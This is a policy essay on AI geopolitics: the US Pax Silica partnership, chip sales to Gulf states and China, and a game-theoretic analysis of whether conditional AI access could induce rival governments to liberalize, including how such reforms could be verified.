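Pax Silica's founding text, which appears in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, contains something like an offer. Its signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of technologies behind the AI economy. In return, partners coordinate to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the control of "countries or entities of concern" and act together against unfair trade practices such as dumping.

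A second version, the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website, is milder. It refers to "excessive" dependencies where the first text had "coercive" ones, and it leaves out the countries of concern. Neither version contains the word "democracy" or mentions elections or human rights.

The membership confirms that trustworthiness here has little to do with how a country is governed. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. Hereditary rulers govern both countries, and neither allows political parties. Qatar ended elections to its advisory council by referendum in November 2024, three years after holding the first ones. Canada and Mexico, which both hold competitive elections, were still outside the group after its June summit. Critics mention their omission, according to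 Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

The United States chose its partners in Pax Silica for what they could supply. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* reports that the group is billed as a "coalition of capabilities", in which the Gulf states supply energy and capital and Australia supplies minerals. Limiting membership to democracies would have excluded the Gulf states and their capital.

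The 35 governments that signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in June supported domestic rules that promote investment and let companies test and deploy AI. The statement mentions the rule of law once, in a closing list of shared values that also includes entrepreneurship and innovation. O'Keefe and Amodei would both require members to regulate dangerous AI more strictly, which is close to the opposite of what the American government was asking for.

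The statement also discusses jointly exporting "our AI stack", meaning the chips, networks and software that AI runs on. Amodei's essay of the same month criticizes governments for treating AI this way, as a matter of trade policy.

The San Francisco Declaration of November 15 took a similar approach. Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States signed it. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the declaration's aims include stopping the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. None of the reported commitments deals with civil or political rights.

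It is also unclear how much the partners will get. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### The letter to 35 countries

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the governments that had signed the June statement. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters the point was that countries could not have it both ways. Reuters could not find out when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change, and the State Department declined to comment (Stanciuc 2026, *Pax Silica*).

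Kazakhstan had prompted the alarm by joining Pax Silica, an American technology partnership, in June and then joining China's framework. It is the only country known to have joined both. The United States wants Kazakhstan's minerals, so carrying out a threat to expel it would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan's trade status still depends on its emigration policy under the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and its membership in Pax Silica may come to depend on not belonging to China's framework.

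The draft letter is the clearest case so far of a government making a place in an AI partnership depend on a political choice. The choice concerns foreign policy, and a partner could make it without changing how it governs. The condition is also aimed at the problem of the alternative supplier. The EU lost Yanukovych to a better Russian offer in 2013, and the State Department would try to prevent a similar loss by forbidding its partners to accept rival offers. But Stanciuc notes that the Pax Silica framework is non-binding, which leaves Washington with little means of enforcement except exclusion from future projects.

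### Chips for the Gulf and for China

The American government decides on the largest chip sales separately from Pax Silica, which does not sell chips. The published terms of its deals with the Gulf monarchies concern security and money. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a very large AI data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to stop the chips from reaching other countries, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as its own.

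That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or the equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024.

The Emirati government describes its side of the partnership in similar terms. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, an official promises investments, shared projects and continued trust. The full contracts are not public and could contain unreported political terms. That seems unlikely, because American officials would have had good reason to publicize a human rights concession when members of Congress criticized the sales.

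Washington has even given its main rival access in return for money. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which were powerful but not its best, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He did not ask for safety commitments like those in the deal that Singer opposes, or for the restraint that Corr wanted in exchange for AI.

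Human rights have affected some American decisions about AI technology. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to SenseTime, Hikvision and other Chinese companies for their part in the surveillance and repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. These restrictions penalize particular companies. They don't make China's access conditional on political reform, since Washington did not offer Beijing chips or models in return for closing the detention camps.

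### What China offers

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Qi and Yin report that China has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and they present its open-source models, which anyone can download, as a public good. They mention no condition about how the recipients govern themselves. Because they work for a state newspaper, they would be unlikely to dwell on what China wants in return for its help, but it would be strange for Beijing to demand domestic political reform.

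China objects to political conditions in principle. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. Its newspapers now make the same complaint about Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicizing the AI supply chain. Li Yong, a trade expert whom Qi and Yin interviewed, accuses Washington of lowering a "digital curtain" across the world market.

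The complaint about exclusive groups is fair, at least if Washington sends the letter. The complaint about ideology fits Amodei's plan much better than it fits American policy, which has admitted absolute monarchies and does not require any partner to become more democratic. In 2026, an autocrat who wants AI without conditions about domestic reform can therefore turn to Washington as well as Beijing.

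## Whether an AI offer could change a rival government

No government has offered advanced AI to a rival in return for political reform, so we can only estimate the result. A ruler accepts an offer when (q − r) × B > C, where C is the added risk of losing power (s) multiplied by what power is worth to the ruler (V). AI could make B larger than it was in any earlier offer, but it also changes the other terms, mostly in ways that make agreement harder.

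### What the supplier could give

Besides products, model access and the means to build AI, a supplier could offer part of the money AI earns, as *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Reward | Value to the population | Value to the ruler | Military use | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
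| Medicines | High | Low, unless the ruler is ill | Little | Supplier can stop deliveries, but others may copy the drug |
| Hosted access | High once businesses rely on it | Moderate | Some, though the supplier can monitor it | Immediate |
| Chips | Moderate | High | High | Supplier can stop sales, but delivered chips work for years |
| Model weights | High | High | High | Impossible |

The safest rewards to offer are worth the least to the ruler who must accept the terms. A new cancer drug might save thousands of lives in a dictatorship but earn the dictator only a little popularity. An aging ruler would value a treatment that slowed aging, and might make concessions to get it. But it would also raise V, because a 70-year-old president who expects to live to 100 has more years in office to lose.

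Hosted access becomes more valuable as companies and ministries come to depend on it, but that dependence also exposes them to the same hold-up that Chinese exporters once faced. A cautious government will keep its army and police off a system that foreigners can read or switch off. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests ways for the supplier to limit what the recipient can do with a model, but each of them also lowers B.

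Chips offered in exchange for reform would appeal to a rival government, but supplying them can erode the lead that makes the offer attractive. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Selling China Nvidia's B30A chip would cut that advantage to less than four times.

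B also excludes whatever the target can already buy. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use the leading American chatbots, and that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. A political offer must therefore be something that companies would not otherwise sell.

### What the target could get elsewhere

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Reports from late 2026 differ on whether the gap is shrinking. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3% in October, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow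 to as much as nine months. Ahmed cited export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

Both reports could be right, because models with similar test scores can still be months apart. The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, a model eight months behind the leader can handle tasks about 63% as long, compared with 25% if the length doubles every four months.

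Most governments don't need the best model. They can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and no foreign government can then take it away. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese companies have released dozens of open models built on what the German broadcaster DW calls "good enough" technology. A government that wants help reading X-rays has little reason to risk an election for a model four months newer.

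China is much weaker in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projected that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even under generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Beijing can therefore give away a model more easily than the hardware to run it for millions of people. But Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American hardware already runs Chinese models. A government can buy American chips, run Chinese models on them and make no political concessions to either country. Washington could forbid this in its sales contracts, but some buyers might then turn to Huawei.

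China's own AI also depends partly on American technology. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the second part is large, Washington could make its offer more valuable by cutting it off. Nobody outside the companies knows how large it is. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credited efficient engineering for Chinese labs' progress.

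Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a company that would profit from tighter controls, says that closing these gaps might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That lead would raise B for a country that needs the most advanced systems but would change much less for the health ministry.

### What AI does to a ruler's hold on power

Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and those people can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and Ceaușescu fell within days. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this dependence on human enforcers. Software can already track faces and read messages, as it has in Xinjiang. More capable systems could identify likely organizers before they act, with far fewer officers who might refuse orders.

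AI surveillance can make refusing reform safer for a ruler, which raises s, the extra risk of losing power that comes with reform. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of losing power after reform and a 15% chance after refusing it. Then s is 15 percentage points, and if V is 1,000, C (s × V) is 150. If AI surveillance cuts the risk after refusing to 5%, s rises to 25 points and C to 250. Automation may also make the ruler less dependent on the public, because a government that collects most of its revenue from a few automated industries has less reason to worry about strikes or unhappy taxpayers.

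Falling behind in AI could instead make refusal riskier for the ruler. Officers who think their army can no longer defend the country, and business owners who see foreign competitors getting further ahead, may decide to replace him. If this raised the risk of refusing from 15% to 35%, s would be minus 5 points and C would be minus 50, so the ruler would gain from reform even without a reward. By many accounts, Gorbachev pursued reform partly because he feared the Soviet Union was falling behind the West in technology.

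But a frightened ruler may try to catch up instead of liberalizing. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay on American economic pressure, says that export controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they could not rely on another power for anything critical to national security. Fear of falling behind makes a ruler more likely to accept political reform in exchange for AI only if the ruler doubts that the country can catch up alone and thinks reform is less dangerous than decline. China's leaders have good reason to think they can catch up alone and that reform is the greater danger, since their laboratories are only months behind and the Soviet Union broke up during its reforms.

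For most autocrats, the surveillance effect is probably stronger than the fear effect. It doesn't require the newest models, and China exports the equipment without requiring elections. The fear effect depends on a gap large enough for generals and business owners to notice. A sudden military defeat or years of visibly slower growth could make it the stronger one.

AI may also make sham reform less risky for rulers. A ruler who uses it to learn which voters are wavering and which activists could unite the opposition can hold an election with less risk of losing. The supplier would then get a concession that changed little.

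### Why a growing lead makes the promise harder to believe

EU candidates worried that the member states would change their minds. A country bargaining over AI has that worry too, and also has to consider that the supplier may become much stronger while the deal is running. The problem develops in steps:

1. At the start, the rival has something the supplier wants, and it can hurt the supplier if the supplier cheats.
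2. The rival complies, perhaps by halting its most advanced AI work or by loosening its political control.
3. The supplier's lead grows, partly because the rival has complied.
4. The rival can now do less damage in response to a broken promise, while keeping the promise costs the supplier as much as before.
5. Eventually the supplier gains more by breaking the deal than by keeping it, so it stops paying or demands new concessions.
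6. The rival can foresee all this at the start, so it refuses.

Suppose keeping the deal costs the supplier 20 a year, and the rival could retaliate by doing damage worth 50. If the supplier's growing lead reduces that damage by 30% a year, it falls to 35 in the second year, 24.5 in the third and about 17 in the fourth, when the supplier starts to do better by breaking its word. The rival should therefore value a ten-year promise as three years of payments, and perhaps less, because a rival that expects to be cheated in the fourth year may cheat in the third.

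A supplier that is sincere when it signs may later gain the power to break its promises with little harm to itself. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and in 1995 James Fearon used it to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Justen adds that other governments may turn down deals they would otherwise want if they merely believe the supplier will gain this power.

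This weakens an argument for building a large lead before negotiating. Anthropic writes that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". A larger lead makes the reward more valuable and exclusion more painful, but it also lowers q, because the supplier will need the other side's cooperation less and less.

American elections also make it doubtful that a deal would last. The United States agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program, then withdrew in 2018 under a new president, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A ten-year AI deal would almost certainly outlast the term of the president who signed it. If a later president withdrew, an autocrat who had allowed free elections might already have lost office and be unable to reverse the concession.

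### How to make the promise more believable

One remedy is to exchange small steps. Justen suggests that China might halt parts of its AI program without dismantling them, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. This protects China for a while, but after two years of rapid progress elsewhere, a halted program would be a poor fallback, and its best engineers may have left. Political reform is also harder to divide into steps. A government can release prisoners a few at a time, but a president who loses an election loses power all at once.

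A third party could hold the AI system offered as a reward. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute access to them. If such a body kept a copy of a model in a neutral country, Washington alone could not cut off a complying government. But Washington could still stop sending new versions, and within a year or so the copy might be worth little. The custodian would also need enough chips and electricity to run the model and enough security to prevent theft. Few neutral countries could refuse a much stronger supplier that demanded the copy back.

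Escrow, in which a neutral party holds money that a cheating side would forfeit, has a similar weakness. A $100 billion deposit might restrain a government today but not one that expected AI to earn it trillions. The deposit must also be safe from the supplier and its allies. Western governments had a strong reason to freeze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, but other governments noticed that they too could lose access to assets held abroad.

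Joint ownership offers more protection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several plans for shared laboratories, including one called the Multinational AGI Consortium. A government with its own staff in the laboratory and a veto over major training runs would not have to rely on the supplier's goodwill. EU members have this kind of protection.

The supplier would then share power as well as benefits. In a deal for political reform, it would give a veto to the government it considered too repressive to trust with AI. If it waited to share power until that government had liberalized, the joint project could not serve as a guarantee during the reform.

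A rival can also protect itself against a broken promise by keeping the ability to hurt the other side. China has nuclear weapons and, according to China Focus, controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths. Washington has a reason to keep its word as long as China can use these to hurt the United States. This protection would fail if AI gave the United States substitutes for rare earths and an effective missile defense, but both are still speculative.

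### Whether the supplier could keep saying no

Medicine is especially hard to withhold. In 2001, after worldwide protests on behalf of people with AIDS, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa's government over a law allowing cheaper medicines. American sanctions on Iran exempt most medicines, though cautious banks still obstruct the trade. A democracy that withheld a cure for cancer until a dictator held elections would punish patients who had no say in the matter, and its own voters would probably object.

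The supplier also has its own reasons to share some products unconditionally. If AI produces a better way to detect new viruses, every country is safer when its neighbors have it. A rival can expect to receive that technology whether or not it reforms its courts and elections.

Companies lobby against withholding technology. China Focus notes that several American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, have at times earned more revenue in China than at home. This gives them the same reason to lobby that Boeing had in 1994. Beijing has also seen Washington allow H200 sales in return for money, and will expect it to allow more if paid enough.

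A government cannot withhold technology that has already leaked, however determined it is. Chips reach rivals through middlemen in third countries, and competitors who buy access to a company's model use its answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Closing these routes would burden the supplier, which would have to check its own paying customers.

A club of countries can withhold AI more effectively than a single supplier if all its members refuse to sell. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues under which certified states would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. That would stop a company in one member country from making a sale that a company in another had turned down. But China would have no reason to join a club that required elections for certification, so the restriction would not cover the largest alternative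 supplier.

### Three illustrative targets

The figures below are invented to show how the terms combine for three governments. All three face the same regime-level demand for free elections and independent courts. The first is a small autocracy that depends on the supplier's loans and market. The second already holds elections that the president could lose, though the courts and television favor him. The third builds its own advanced AI.

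| | Small dependent state | Mid-sized state with contested elections | Near-equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI offer to the ruler | 200 | 150 | 300 |
| Share available elsewhere | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| B, the remaining reward | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| q, chance of payment after complying | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| r, chance of payment after refusing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Worth of the offer, (q − r) × B | 48 | 22.5 | 6 |
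| s, added risk of losing power | 20% | 3% | 40% |
| V, value of holding power | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| C, compliance cost | 200 | 15 | 400 |
| B needed for acceptance | Over 333 | Over 50 | Over 4,000 |

Only the mid-sized state accepts the offer, and by a small margin. Its president already risks losing elections, so fairer ones add little risk, and he can expect a safe retirement. But if companies start selling him the same technology anyway and r rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the offer is worth only 15, which just equals what he would lose by accepting. His decision therefore depends mainly on whether the supplier can withhold the technology.

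The small state refuses even though it believes the supplier. Perfect credibility would raise the offer's value to 80, and removing every alternative as well would raise it to 200, which only equals the cost. If s fell below 4.8%, the original offer would be enough. The supplier would do better to look for a ruler who expects to win a fair election, as Moi did in Kenya, than to add more AI to the package.

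The rival's rulers would need a reward worth four times as much to them as power itself. This result depends on two assumptions, the size of the reward B and the gap q − r, and correcting only one is not enough. If the rival trusted the promise enough to raise q − r to 0.8, B would still have to be 500, more than eight times what is on offer. If B rose to 1,000 but the gap stayed at 0.1, the offer would be worth 100 against a cost of 400. With B at 1,000, the rival would accept only if the promise were credible enough to raise the gap above 0.4.

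### The case that AI is different

A supporter of Amodei's original plan could object that these figures treat AI as one more trade benefit. If AI added 10% to a $30 trillion economy, the gain would be $3 trillion a year, roughly a thousand times what the EU planned to spend on all its candidates. A coalition with trillions to spend could offer $100 million each to the 10,000 people a regime most depends on, or $1 trillion in total. Ministers, generals and police chiefs could then retire rich, whereas the benefits of trade go mainly to exporters and shoppers.

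Military superiority would strengthen the offer further. If the coalition's weapons made a rival's army useless, refusing would no longer preserve the ruler's position. The army might turn on a leader who had let this happen, which would lower s, and ruling a country that could not defend itself would be worth less, which would lower V. A coalition that strong could also protect former rulers in exile. No earlier supplier combined such a large reward with such a strong threat, so the failures of tariffs and association agreements may be weak evidence of how this offer would fare.

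The argument is right that a large enough B and a small enough C would persuade anyone who believed the offer. But the military half of the offer makes the financial half less credible. Once the coalition can easily defeat a rival, it no longer needs to pay the rival's elite, and the elite knows this. If the coalition pays in advance, 10,000 people can take the money and keep their jobs. If it pays afterward, they have to trust foreigners they can no longer hurt, as well as a new government at home that may want to put them on trial. Charles Taylor, who trusted such a promise in 2003, was later imprisoned.

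The rival would also have time to react before the coalition's superiority was complete. It could race to build its own systems, steal the coalition's or, as Justen warns, attack American data centers. Its leaders might consider any of these safer than surrendering power to people who promised to be generous.

American policy toward the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949 is a partial precedent. The United States then had the only nuclear weapons and by far the richest economy. In 1947 it invited the Soviet Union and eastern Europe to take part in the Marshall Plan, its program for rebuilding Europe. Stalin refused the aid and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse it too. He had also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and he tested his own bomb in August 1949. A large reward and a military monopoly did not stop him from tightening his hold on eastern Europe.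 The precedent is only partial because the United States had not asked him for free elections at home and never seriously threatened to use the bomb to get them.

Payment did help secure a concession from the Soviet Union once it was weaker. In 1990 West Germany agreed to give Moscow 12 billion marks and an interest-free loan of 3 billion more, largely to pay for withdrawing Soviet troops from East Germany and housing them at home. The last troops left in 1994. Gorbachev needed the money badly and had already given up on holding eastern Europe by force. Outsiders could also count the departing troops, and the deal did not require him to give up power at home.

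An AI offer could therefore work if the ruling group were already divided or in decline, so that s was low beforehand. The coalition's lead would have to be large enough to make the reward scarce, but the target would need some way to make the coalition deliver it, such as assets beyond the coalition's reach or a share in controlling the AI itself. These conditions are easiest to imagine in a smaller autocracy during a succession crisis. To move a confident nuclear power with its own AI industry, the coalition would need a lead decisive enough to make refusal hopeless, and with such a lead, few people in the rival country would have reason to believe its promises. If the rival gave in anyway, it would be yielding to a military threat rather than accepting conditional access.

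### Narrow demands and how to check them

The student essay in China Focus uses three tests from William Norris, who studies economic statecraft. Pressure works when the target needs the good more than the supplier needs the target, when no substitute exists, and when the demand is small enough for the target to grant. The first two are hard to meet with AI, so the third matters more. The next table reuses the values of the offer from the three illustrative targets and compares them with the burden of complying with smaller requests.

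| | Small dependent state | Mid-sized state with contested elections | Near-equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the offer | 48 | 22.5 | 6 |
| Cost of freeing a list of prisoners | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cost of limiting AI surveillance | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| Cost of free elections and independent courts | 200 | 15 | 400 |

All three governments would free the prisoners, though the rival would only narrowly agree. This matches what China did in 1993 and 1994, when it released some well-known dissidents even though it doubted the American threat. Limits on surveillance would be harder to accept, though the demand looks similarly narrow, because an autocrat who has replaced informers with software would be giving up a main support of the regime. The small state narrowly refuses these limits and might accept them for a better reward, while the rival refuses by a wide margin.

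Outsiders can check prisoner releases by name. Families and lawyers can confirm that a prisoner is home, and the Red Cross can visit those still in prison. The supplier also has to count new arrests, or a government can arrest more people and trade their release too. Under a fair test, the supplier would track the number of political prisoners over several years and give the government no credit for releasing anyone whom the police detained again in that time.

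Surveillance is much harder to inspect. A camera on a street corner looks the same whether its software counts cars or follows a journalist. Inspectors could examine purchasing contracts, visit data centers and audit police search records, if the government preserved those records honestly. If the supplier hosts the model, it can watch for misuse on its own computers. But the police could run a downloaded model on their own machines for surveillance and use the hosted one for routine work such as tax forms. Leaks may reveal more than inspections. Much of what outsiders know about the surveillance system in Xinjiang comes from leaked police and government documents.

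Some demands on AI don't affect a ruler's hold on power. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither gave the other anything in return. China Focus proposes building on this with shared limits on AI that improves itself without human approval, helps design weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyberattacks on its own. Both countries would test models against these limits before release. This would require restraint but not political liberalization, and the sacrifices involved would be mostly commercial and military.

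Liberalization takes longest to verify because it has to last. Election observers can compare official results with counts taken at a sample of polling stations. The Chilean opposition ran its own count in the 1988 referendum on General Augusto Pinochet's rule, which made it harder for him to deny that he had lost. Outsiders can assess courts by looking at who appoints judges and how often citizens win cases against the government. The second check requires published judgments, and China has removed many from its public database since 2021.

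A government can gain from fake reforms if they take long enough to detect. Suppose it receives AI benefits worth 20 a year and spends a total of 10 on reforms that exist only on paper. If observers take two years to notice, the government comes out 30 ahead before the supplier cuts it off. The supplier could hold back most of the reward until the reforms had survived a change of government, which is the clearest evidence that they are real. But the ruler who took the risk of reforming would then be out of office before most of the reward arrived.

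AI surveillance also makes election monitoring less reliable. Observers may find a secret ballot and an honest count on election day even though the police had already used AI to identify the opposition's best organizers and quietly pressed them to stay home. A supplier that offered AI in exchange for free elections would therefore have to inspect the government's surveillance too, which the autocrats in this example would resist almost as much as the elections.
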